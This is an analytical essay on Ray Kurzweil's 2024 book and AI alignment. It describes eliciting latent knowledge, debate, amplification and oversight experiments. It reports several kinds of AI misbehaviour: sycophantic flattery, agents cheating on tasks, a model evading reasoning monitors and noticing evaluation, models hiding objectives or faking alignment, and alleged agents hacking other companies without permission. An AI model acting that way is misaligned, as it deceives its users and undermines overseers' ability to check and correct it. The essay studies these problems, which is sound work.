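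This reply is weak. Virtual reality might help people take in more information, but they would still think at the speed of neurons, and Losey quotes Kurzweil's own view that the artificial substrate is millions of times faster. At a million to one, a one-second human pause would be equivalent to eleven and a half days for the machine. Cassandra was also asking about the AI's motives. Even if people could keep up, the AI would need a reason to continue consulting them.

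Losey hopes everyone will have the right to decline the merger. Kurzweil's new definition of the problem would not help those who declined, because they would still be ordinary humans living beside a superintelligence.

Kurzweil's plainest statement about control in the extract is that "we are not doomed to failure in controlling these perils," meaning biotechnology, nanotechnology and superintelligent AI. He denies only that failure is certain, and his evidence is that people have so far avoided nuclear war. He writes about controlling the perils, which Hibbard's reply to the 2005 book implies is different from controlling the AI. According to Shortform, he says that AI is a distinct challenge because it could exceed human control, but that people can use AI to make AI safer.

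### What is thin or missing

Several reviewers wanted more about the dangers. Sarosiek, in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, criticises the book for neglecting the ethical, social and existential dilemmas of the changes it predicts. Losey, who liked it much better, admits that it could fairly be criticised for not covering the dangers in enough depth, but says that plenty of other people write about them. This is a reasonable defence of Kurzweil's choice of emphasis, but it doesn't help readers judge whether his optimism is justified, because they have to weigh it against dangers he has barely described.

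The biggest omission in the extract is an explanation of why an AI might seek power. In Kurzweil's examples, a person sends the drone, authorises the missile defence or asks the question. But an AI could pursue almost any goal more effectively with more money and computers, and could not pursue it at all if somebody switched it off. It might therefore resist people without malice, much as Yudkowsky's car-painting AI would resist a change of colour. Honigmann lists AI running rogue among the threats in the book's penultimate chapter, but the extract does not explain how or why that would happen.

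Kurzweil's warning about deception is also incomplete. An AI that tells people what they want to hear may simply have learned that pleasing answers earn rewards. Alignment researchers also worry about an AI that behaves well in training to protect its own goals, because it expects its trainers to change them if it misbehaves.

Kurzweil also gives no probability of catastrophe in the extract, only the words "cautiously optimistic". This is a little odd, since he predicts a particular year for AGI. Nobody can reliably calculate such a probability, so he may have been wise not to offer one. But readers can't tell whether he thinks the chance is one in a thousand or one in five, and those estimates would justify very different precautions.

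Finally, people could gradually lose their influence, without any AI rebelling, as companies and armies came to need them less. Kurzweil discusses automation at length, but in Shortform's summary he treats it mainly as a problem of jobs and income. He expects AI to make rich countries wealthy enough to adopt a universal basic income or similar policy. That income would not replace the influence people have when others need their work. People who live on state payments have much less to withhold than workers who can strike or soldiers who can refuse to fire.

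Kurzweil says the powers of AI should be "broadly distributed", and he thinks the fear that wealthy elites would hoard the new abundance rests on a misunderstanding. Honigmann asks whether Kurzweil has ever met any of the wealthy elite, and adds that political systems' ability to cope with such challenges has not been improving exponentially.

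## What does he expect of alignment research, and has it delivered?

Kurzweil expects alignment research to succeed, largely because he thinks AI will help with it. In 2005 he wrote that no purely technical strategy would work against a superintelligence. In the 2024 book he wants people to make AI systems safe and aligned instead of defending a line between humans and machines, and he names research projects that might show how. That research has made progress, but mostly in small experiments where someone already knew the right answer. Nobody has shown that any of the methods would work on an AI far more capable than the people checking it.

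In the extract from the chapter on peril, Kurzweil singles out "eliciting latent knowledge", which he calls "promising". Shortform reports that the book also covers imitative generalization, which is meant to make an AI's reasoning more like a person's. It also reports that the book covers systems in which AIs examine each other's reasoning and flag problems for human analysts, which is roughly how a method called AI safety via debate works. Kurzweil also includes iterated amplification, in which people use weaker AIs to help them align stronger ones.

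Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, contributed to all four ideas. Kurzweil therefore relies on one fairly small school, and he says little about people who doubt that such work will be enough. A reader's review on the forum LessWrong, *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil*, criticizes the chapter for leaving out Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who consider the danger grave.

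### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in a December 2021 report of that name. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault, while a camera shows the owners what is inside. The designers train one part of the system, the predictor, to forecast what the camera will show after any series of actions. The designers then choose the actions whose forecast video looks best to them.

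This works until the plans become too complicated for people to follow. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The video looks perfect, but to forecast it accurately, the predictor may well have had to represent the theft and the picture somewhere in its network. If so, the network contains the information that the diamond is gone, and the owners would like a way to extract that information.

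The obvious solution is to train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions in plain language. The designers reward the reporter for correct answers in cases where they are sure whether the diamond is there, and hope that it will also be correct when they aren't sure.

Unfortunately, two very different reporters would get a perfect score in training. A "direct translator" finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. The designers know the truth in every training case, so what a person would believe is true, and the two reporters agree. They disagree only when people are mistaken, and people can't supply the correct answers to train on in those cases, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Kurzweil's cancer example has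 the same problem, except that here the misleading coincidence is between the truth and human opinion, and it holds in all the training data by construction.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a solution through a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it fails. The builder might give AI assistants to the people who label the data, so that they see through more tricks. The breaker replies that the reporter could then learn to simulate these better-informed people, and would still fail when a trick was too subtle for them.

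The builder might instead penalise complicated reporters, because looking up an answer ought to be simpler than simulating a person. But a very capable predictor might use concepts quite unlike human ones, and a direct translator would then need an enormous dictionary. A model of a human would stay the same size however powerful the predictor became, so past some point the penalty would favour the human simulator. Penalising slow reporters has a similar problem, since translation might also take a lot of computation.

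In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, but none solved the problem.

The breaker's job is easy, however, because he needs only one conceivable situation in which the method fails. Ordinary training might produce a direct translator most of the time, but the 2021 report requires a method that works even in the worst case, so as not to rely on favourable conditions. That seems reasonable when the system might be a superintelligence. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the aim as finding an "impossible-to-fake sign of honesty".

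Kurzweil was sensible to pick this project, because it avoids part of his own objection about superhuman explanations. His Go player could never follow the program's strategy, but he could understand the answer to "Am I going to lose?" Someone presented with a superintelligence's pension reform could likewise ask whether pensioners would be poorer in thirty years. A truthful yes or no would be very useful even if the reasoning behind it were incomprehensible, but it would be hard to know whether the answer was truthful.

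### Reading knowledge out of a model

Researchers have tried to do this with real language models, with mixed results. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) used no human labels, so that there would be no human mistakes to imitate. They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the network's internal activity. They then searched that activity for a pattern that behaved as truth should. If the pattern assigned "yes" a probability of 0.9, it had to assign "no" about 0.1, and it couldn't assign 0.5 to every answer.

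The method was on average 4 percent more accurate than asking the model directly, across six models and ten sets of questions. It also stayed accurate when misleading prompts led the model to give wrong answers. This was striking because the researchers had never given the method any information about which answers were true.

But other things besides truth also flip between "yes" and "no". In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added the opinion of a character called Alice to the texts. The method then tended to find Alice's opinion instead of the truth. Alice is a small version of the human simulator, and nothing in the method's mathematics distinguished her opinion from a fact.

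In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues had more success using some human labels. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text and to answer correctly otherwise. They also trained simple probes, small programs that read a network's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. The models' own answers separated the two less well when Bob was present, and the best probe recovered 89 percent of that loss. It recovered 75 percent on questions harder than those it had been trained on.

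The 75 percent figure is more important, because people will always have to train the probe on questions they can answer and then rely on it for ones they can't. The result is encouraging, but the researchers introduced the errors themselves, through fairly light extra training on a model that already held the right answers. A model that had learned to mislead people throughout its training might store its knowledge in a form that is harder for a probe to read.

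In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested a case closer to the real worry. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to admit this. Four teams then tried to find the model's hidden goal. Three teams could inspect the model's internals and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

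So investigators can sometimes find what a model conceals, but the three successful teams had access that outsiders rarely get. They also knew there was something to find, and were at least as clever as the model. In a real audit of a superintelligence, the auditors would be less clever than the model and wouldn't know whether it was concealing anything.

In 2022, Karnofsky put the odds of "basic mind-reading" at about even if transformative AI was less than a decade away, and thought success likely if it was several decades away. Basic mind-reading meant being able to tell whether an AI is deceiving people or has a goal they didn't intend. Kurzweil expects AGI by 2029, so the roughly even odds apply on Kurzweil's timeline.

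### How AI could help people supervise AI

More broadly, Kurzweil hopes AI will help people solve alignment. He says in the extract that AI creates new technical threats but "will also radically enhance our ability to deal with those threats." In 2005 he gave the same answer for viruses and nanobots, but he did not think it could work for AI.

Karnofsky explains the situation with an analogy from Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no references for the applicants and must choose using an interview or trial he invents himself. Some applicants want to help him, some will say whatever pleases him, and some plan to rob him. He can't tell them apart by asking. But if he could get them to criticise each other, he might only have to check a few simple facts.

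Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a training method in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AIs give different answers to a person's question, then take turns making short arguments and pointing out faults in what the other has said. The person decides which AI was more truthful and useful, and only that AI receives a reward. The AIs learn from the results of many such debates.

In the paper's example, somebody asks two AIs where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person doesn't need to know everything about Bali, because the dispute now depends only on how long it takes to get a passport.

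There is a mathematical argument that this might work. A judge with limited time and one adviser can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two opposing advisers who play perfectly, the same judge can settle what mathematicians believe is a much larger class of problems. For example, fully checking a claim that White can force a win from some chess position means examining a huge tree of moves and replies. In a debate, the opponent picks the reply he thinks refutes the claim, White answers it, and the judge follows a single line of play to the end.

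Real AIs don't play perfectly. The argument also depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that this sometimes failed when they had people debate difficult questions. A long argument could contain a mistake that neither side could locate, so the honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't show the judge the mistake.

Iterated amplification relies on division of labour. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe it in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. Suppose an official has to judge a pension reform and has an AI assistant that can handle only simple questions. She splits the problem into parts, such as how many people will retire by 2050 and what they will cost, and gives each part to a copy of the assistant. She combines the replies into a better answer than she or the assistant could produce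 alone. The designers then train a new assistant to give that answer directly. She uses copies of the new assistant on harder questions, and the process repeats.

Karnofsky describes a similar setup, in which a slow AI considers hundreds of possibilities for each line of code and a fast one learns to imitate the slow one's choices. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification only on small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network. These puzzles divide neatly into parts, and it isn't clear that every important question does. Small errors could also build up. If each round had a 99 percent chance of keeping the assistant trustworthy, the chance that it would remain trustworthy through fifty rounds would be only about 60 percent.

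Imitative generalization deals with what an AI learns from its data. Christiano proposed the idea in 2020 and Beth Barnes explained it more fully the next year. Normally nobody can read the rule that a network has found in its examples. In imitative generalization, the AI instead searches for a written explanation, *z*, that a person could use to predict the examples. It looks for the *z* with the highest value of

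log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where P(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the explanation, and each P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that a person using it would give to the correct label *y* for example *x*. People, or AIs trained to imitate them, then use the winning explanation on new cases.

In the case of the AI that mistook a harmless mutation for a sign of cancer, "Cells with this mutation are cancerous" would fit the hospital's data very well, but a pathologist who knew the mutation was harmless would give it a low P(*z*). An explanation based on the shape of the cells could then score higher overall, even if it fit the data slightly less well. But the method can't remove errors that people would make themselves. Many mutations do cause cancer, so a pathologist who hadn't studied this one might find the bad explanation plausible.

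All these methods have a circularity problem, because the AI that helps with the checking must be trustworthy too. If the official's assistants slant their replies, her combined answer will be slanted, and so will the next assistant. In imitative generalization, the best explanation of a complicated subject might fill a library, and people would need another AI to tell them what was in it. In debate, the judge doesn't have to trust either AI, but the two must really be opponents, and two copies of one model may have the same blind spots or even the same unwanted goal.

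Using AI to supervise stronger AI isn't necessarily circular. The first helper can be a weak system that people can check thoroughly, and each helper then has to supervise something only slightly stronger. Because the gap at each step would be small, this would partly answer Kurzweil's old rule that a greater intelligence always gets around a lesser one. Whether people can still trust the later helpers is partly an experimental question.

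### What happened when people tried it

Debate did well in its best-known early test on language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. For each question, one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. The researchers also ran debates with the two answers swapped, so that a judge's preference for the first answer would not decide the outcome. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked genuine quotations.

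Human judges chose the correct answer 60 percent of the time without a debate, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and 88 percent of the time after reading one. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges from 48 to 76 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive also helped the judges find the truth, although it could have helped the debaters arguing for wrong answers just as much.

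Marked quotations could give these judges the text they lacked, but quotations cannot make up for the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and the person supervising it. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this problem in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), which added questions in mathematics, programming and logic. On every kind of task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. But when the judge already had all the relevant information and was merely the weaker reasoner, as a person supervising Kurzweil's superintelligence would be, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone.

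In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how far such supervision could go. They measured how performance at debate changes with a model's general capability, then modelled a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger AI becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They expressed capability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven.

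At a gap of 400 points, oversight by debate succeeded 51.7 percent of the time, and the rate fell further for stronger systems. Even if the rate had stayed the same, two steps of that size in a row would both succeed only about 27 percent of the time. A real project's odds could differ, because these figures come from curves fitted to a game, and a developer could combine debate with other methods or avoid such large steps. But succeeding about half the time is a poor result for what the paper calls a key strategy for controlling superintelligence.

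OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) is more encouraging about weak teachers. Burns and colleagues used a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, to train GPT-4 on language tasks. With one adjustment to the training, GPT-4 did more than copy its teacher's mistakes. It performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above the teacher but below what it could do with correct labels. A strong model evidently already understands a lot and needs the teacher mainly to indicate the task. However, human mistakes are more systematic than GPT-2's fairly haphazard ones, so a strong model may find them easier to learn, as the human simulator does.

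### Handing over the research

Besides supervision, AI could carry out alignment research itself. Karnofsky suggests starting with deliberately limited AIs, for instance ones trained to write the code a particular person would write rather than whatever code best achieves some goal. Such an AI would have less scope to invent dangerous methods. If it could do alignment research, people might use it to make its more powerful successors safe.

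OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in July 2023, when it formed a "superalignment" team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, but dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned.

In July 2025 Anthropic published *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, in which an AI agent played the same auditing game as the human teams, working alone to find the goal that Marks and colleagues had hidden. A single investigation succeeded 13 percent of the time. When the researchers ran many investigations and had another agent pool the findings, success rose to 42 percent. The human teams with similar access did better, but agents are cheap to run in large numbers, and models have become far more capable since.

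Kurzweil was therefore right to expect that AI would contribute. It is less clear whether anyone could rely on its contribution. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so the author's honesty doesn't matter, but no such checker exists for alignment. If an AI produced a five-hundred-page argument that its successor was safe, people would have to judge the argument themselves, and they would again be in the position of the child interviewing adults. Auditing games avoid this problem only because the researchers planted the secret and know when someone has found it.

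Karnofsky also sees a risk that has little to do with trust, because AIs that can do alignment research can probably also do research on making AI more powerful. If developers used them equally for both, capability might stay just as far ahead of safety, so they would have to prioritize safety research and hold back capability research until safety caught up.

### How current models behave

Tests in 2026 show how well current alignment methods work on commercial models. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

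An optimist could reasonably take this as good news, because the tests found a problem after training and the company gave up a release over it. But the alignment methods hadn't prevented the problem. One of the richest AI companies used the best methods it had and still trained a leading model that it considered too badly behaved to sell.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

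| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only weeks after shelving its predecessor, so it seems developers can greatly reduce this kind of cheating if they try. Both models from Google, Kurzweil's employer, did worse than the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of them came last.

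A low rate can still mean many incidents, because a popular agent might run millions of times a day. At 0.8 percent, a million runs like those in the test would include 8,000 with cheating, although everyday tasks may give agents less reason to cheat. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the best score, says that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). Some of its good behaviour may therefore depend on being observed, and we can't tell how much from the cheating rate alone. Eliciting latent knowledge was supposed to remove this difficulty.

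### Do companies put more effort into safety than into new advances?

Kurzweil made his most confident statement about alignment work outside the book, in a Guardian interview published on 29 June. In *AI scientist Ray Kurzweil*, Corbin (2024) asked him about existential risk. She mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google partly over such concerns, and that workers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just called for better whistleblower protection. Kurzweil replied that simply being against AI was not sensible because its advantages were so profound. He added that all the major companies were "putting more effort into making sure their systems are safe" and aligned with human values than into creating new advances.

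Kurzweil gave no figures, and the available ones suggest that he was wrong by a wide margin. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and 100,000 machine learning researchers. At OpenAI, he counted about seven people on the scalable alignment team in a company of about 400, or less than 2 percent. Aschenbrenner, who later joined the superalignment team, thought the company would gladly have hired more, but that few excellent researchers were working on the problem.

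The proportion is similar in published research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2 percent of AI research concerned safety.

These numbers are rough, and Aschenbrenner's date from the year before the interview. OpenAI's superalignment plan is a fairer test, because it was among the largest public commitments by any company. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, which would still have left four-fifths for other uses. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received its share. Leike wrote on leaving, six weeks before the Guardian published Kurzweil's claim, that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

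Kurzweil might have meant safety in a wider sense. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned before releasing it, and a company could also count the staff who filter harmful requests, test products and train models to follow instructions. The share would then be much larger. But training a model to follow instructions also makes it a product people will pay for, so it would be just as fair to count that training as a new advance. It also differs from research on supervising an AI more capable than its makers, which was the subject of the question.

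Companies don't publish accounts that would confirm or refute Kurzweil's claim, and he may know things about Google's budget that outsiders don't. But he spoke to the Guardian in a personal capacity and was describing all the major companies. Without evidence, his claim is not a good reason to feel reassured.

The claim also leaves out other AI developers, as Kurzweil seems to have recognised by the end of the year. In la Repubblica's *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024), he said he was worried about small language models that individuals or groups develop "without adequate controls" and that malicious people could obtain. Better alignment research would do little to make those models safer unless their developers chose to use it.

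## Why does he expect AI to share human values?

Kurzweil gives two reasons to expect that AI will share human values. The first is that developers have to sell each version, so they will build what people want. The second is that AI will eventually be part of the people it serves. He made both arguments in 2005 and repeats them more cautiously in the 2024 book. If they are right, they matter more than any single alignment technique, because they also apply to developers who have no interest in alignment research.

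The market argument has four steps:

1. Developers will approach superintelligence gradually, and each new system has to find buyers.
2. People buy AI that solves their problems and avoid AI that harms them.
3. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to make each system beneficial.
4. So the superintelligence at the end of the series will probably be beneficial too.

The merger argument is shorter:

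1. AI grows out of human civilisation, and people will join it to their own brains.
2. Whatever is part of people has people's values.
3. So AI will have people's values.

In the extract from the chapter on peril, Kurzweil makes both arguments in four sentences. He hardly defends the claims that buyers avoid harmful AI and that whatever is part of us shares our values, and most of the difficulties are with those claims.

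### The wording in 2005 and 2024

| | 2005 book | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| His confidence | "the argument is subtle", but "I believe" it | "One hopeful argument" |
| The market | "each step is subject to market acceptance" | "each step toward superintelligence is subject to market acceptance" |
| AI's place among people | "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains" | "emerging from a deeply integrated economic infrastructure" |
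| The conclusion | "it will reflect our values because it will be us" | "it will reflect our values, because in an important sense it will *be* us" |

Kurzweil never offered either argument as a guarantee. He introduced them in 2005 by warning that there would be "no absolute protection against strong AI". But the 2024 version is weaker. The phrase "one hopeful argument" suggests that other arguments are less hopeful, and "in an important sense" makes a statement of identity closer to a comparison.

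Kurzweil's reason has also changed. In 2005 he said AI would be "us" because it would be inside our bodies and brains. In the 2024 extract he says it will be "us" because it comes out of our economy, and adds that we are "already a human-machine civilization". He still forecasts brain interfaces, but in the extract he uses them to question what "human control" means.

"Us" could mean that AI is a product of our civilisation or that it is part of our brains. AI is already a product of our civilisation, but so are many things that harm people. If AI were part of our brains, it would be much more plausible that it would share our values, but that hasn't happened yet.

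In 2005 Kurzweil contrasted the open market with "secretive government programs". He thought these programs and underground development would together make dangerous uses dominant. He also dropped this comparison in the extract, where he says instead that the most important way to keep AI safe is to protect and improve "our human governance and social institutions".

### The case for the market

The domestication of dogs shows how the market argument could work. Wolves are dangerous, but most dogs are friendly because people spent thousands of years keeping and breeding the animals they liked living with. They did this without needing a theory of canine motivation. Buyers of AI might similarly keep the systems that help them and drop the rest. This could happen faster, because a company can retrain a model in much less time than it takes to breed a dog.

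Kurzweil is also right to stress that progress comes in steps. When companies sell a series of steadily improving products, millions of people find the faults of each one while it is still fairly weak, and the companies can use what they learn to build the next. If a secret project went straight from an early lab experiment to a superintelligence, nobody outside it would see the faults until the system was too powerful to correct.

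But this is learning by trial and error, and Kurzweil said in 2005 that people could not rely on trial and error for existential risks. Market acceptance can improve a product when customers survive its failures. The argument covers superintelligence only if the faults of the last and most dangerous system resemble those that buyers had already found in earlier, weaker ones.

Buyers also select for what they can see. Dog breeders have produced flat-faced breeds that struggle to breathe, because people liked the faces.

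### The chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's explanation shows how customers' approval can make a product worse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several signals combine to score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was a very direct form of market acceptance because it trained the model to win customers' approval.

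The updated model became sycophantic, a word Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who judge them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks several changes, including the new ratings, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

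Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A few paragraphs before his market argument, Kurzweil warns about AI that tells people what they want to hear, but he doesn't consider that market acceptance could be one of the causes. Flattery satisfies users, at least for a while. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

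An optimist can answer that OpenAI corrected the fault within a few days, in a product that then had 500 million weekly users. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday its staff could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even when the user numbers looked good.

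The episode was easy to correct for two reasons, and neither would necessarily apply to a superintelligence. The change was sudden, so people could compare the new model with the one they had used the week before. Fewer of them would have noticed if the same change had happened gradually over two years. OpenAI could also recall the new model and restore the old one. In 2005 Kurzweil accepted Yudkowsky's point that nobody could recall a strong AI once it was improving itself.

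### What buyers cannot see, and people who bought nothing

Nearly eighteen months later, several states argued in court that ChatGPT's tendency to please users was part of OpenAI's business. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed later in October, as The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports.

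Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, alleges that OpenAI concealed features that made ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", and that its design keeps people using it for as long as possible, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Idaho's complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, alleges that people's growing trust and dependence increased ChatGPT's use, and with it OpenAI's revenue from subscribers and advertisers.

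Advertisers complicate the market argument, because Kurzweil assumes that the buyer is the person whose problem the AI solves. An advertiser pays for users' attention and benefits when they stay on the site, whether or not the conversation helps them.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the complaints describe a façade that included the app's age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research. Customers had no way to check that pledge. If every company says its AI is safe and buyers can't tell which claims are true, a company that spends heavily on safety has higher costs than its rivals but no more customers.

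The complaints also describe harm to people who weren't customers. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters. Shooting victims have no say in whether the shooter subscribes, and the subscription price doesn't include their losses. Economists call such losses an externality, the standard reason why a market can work well for buyers and sellers but badly for everyone else. The claim that people avoid AI that harms *them* may be true, but that wouldn't protect people harmed by someone else's use of it.

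Kansas raises a different problem in its complaint. Its attorney general, Kris Kobach, says OpenAI recently admitted that some of its AI agents had gone online without permission and hacked into other companies. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests its autonomous agents. A model can evidently do damage while its developer is still testing it, before any customer has had a chance to refuse it. So not every step toward superintelligence has to pass the market first. A company might keep its most capable system for itself rather than sell it, and armies want AI for purposes their opponents would not consider beneficial.

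The states still have to prove their allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) that no system is perfect, and that the company has introduced protections for younger users and will keep improving them.

### Can courts make up the difference?

The best reply on Kurzweil's behalf is that a market economy makes companies pay for such harms through lawsuits. If OpenAI has to pay for them, it will try to prevent them in its next model, and so will its competitors. In August 2026 Meta settled claims over its social media products, and many of those claims resemble the states' claims against OpenAI. Courts can also order changes that no customer could demand. According to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), a Reuters story in Report, the states want damages, penalties and changes to how ChatGPT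 works.

This is a good reply for the harms in the lawsuits, but prosecutors and judges are doing the correcting, so the institutions that Kurzweil wants to protect and improve deserve at least as much credit as the market. Those institutions are also slow. Florida, the first state to sue, did so about three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. The same delay, counted from the October suits, would end in 2030, after the date by which Kurzweil expects AGI. By his forecasts, an AI could become far more capable while a case about an earlier version was still in court.

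Damages also stop working as a deterrent when the harm is large enough, because a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose one mistake would cost others $100 billion and another $100 trillion, and either would bankrupt the company. The threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid the second mistake than the first, even though the second is a thousand times worse. And nobody could sue over a catastrophe that killed everyone.

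The states seem to understand that they would have to act earlier in such a case. They are asking for an order that bars OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. If they succeed, judges will have to decide in advance whether the models are aligned, a question Kurzweil expects buyers to settle as the technology develops.

### AGI first, merger later

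Kurzweil's merger argument would avoid these problems if it worked, because people wouldn't need to monitor, sue or boycott a part of themselves. The argument is also stronger than the phrase "it will be us" suggests.

In 2005 Kurzweil expected AI to resemble people partly because researchers would learn how to build it by studying the brain. Language models instead learned from human writing, and they have absorbed a great deal of what people have said about kindness, fairness and how to treat one another. A language model is therefore not an alien mind. But human writing also describes every kind of cruelty and fraud, and a machine can know what people value without wanting it, as with Hibbard's smiling dolls.

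A full merger would do more to align AI's interests with ours. If an AI were part of your brain and worked for your purposes, it would harm itself by harming you, and you and it would have much less to disagree about. However, by Kurzweil's own dates, AGI would arrive before the merger. He expects AGI by 2029, brain interfaces starting in the 2030s, and mostly nonbiological thought by the late 2030s.

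If the first interfaces arrive in 2030 and people's thinking becomes mostly nonbiological in 2038, AGI would exist for a year before any interfaces and for about nine years while people still thought mainly with neurons. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months, the amount of computing a dollar buys would grow about a hundredfold over those nine years. He also expects superintelligence in the 2030s. Companies would probably have built and trained it as a separate machine.

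The gap was less obvious in 2005. Kurzweil then expected that in the 2020s people would have software running in their bodies and brains, which governments would occasionally need to monitor. He already predicted human-level AI for 2029, so people would have started merging with computers before computers caught up with them. By 2024 he had put the interfaces in the 2030s but kept the 2029 date for AGI, so the merger no longer comes first. This may be one reason the later wording relies on the economy.

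The merger can't be the source of the AI's good values, because someone who connects his brain to an AI in 2035 connects it to a system that already has goals. Either its developers got those goals right without the merger, or he has given a system with bad goals access to his brain.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. People with enhanced minds might understand AI systems well enough to notice and correct one that was drifting from what they wanted. The merger could then help to *keep* AI aligned after people had got through the most dangerous years by other means. But the enhanced people would still have to keep pace with AIs that ran entirely in data centres and had never been part of anyone.

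### Brain–computer interfaces in 2026

Brain-computer interfaces in late 2026 help people with paralysis operate computers and move their hands, but none makes a healthy person more intelligent. RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) concludes that no device on the market has yet shown robust augmentation beyond normal human abilities in real-world conditions.

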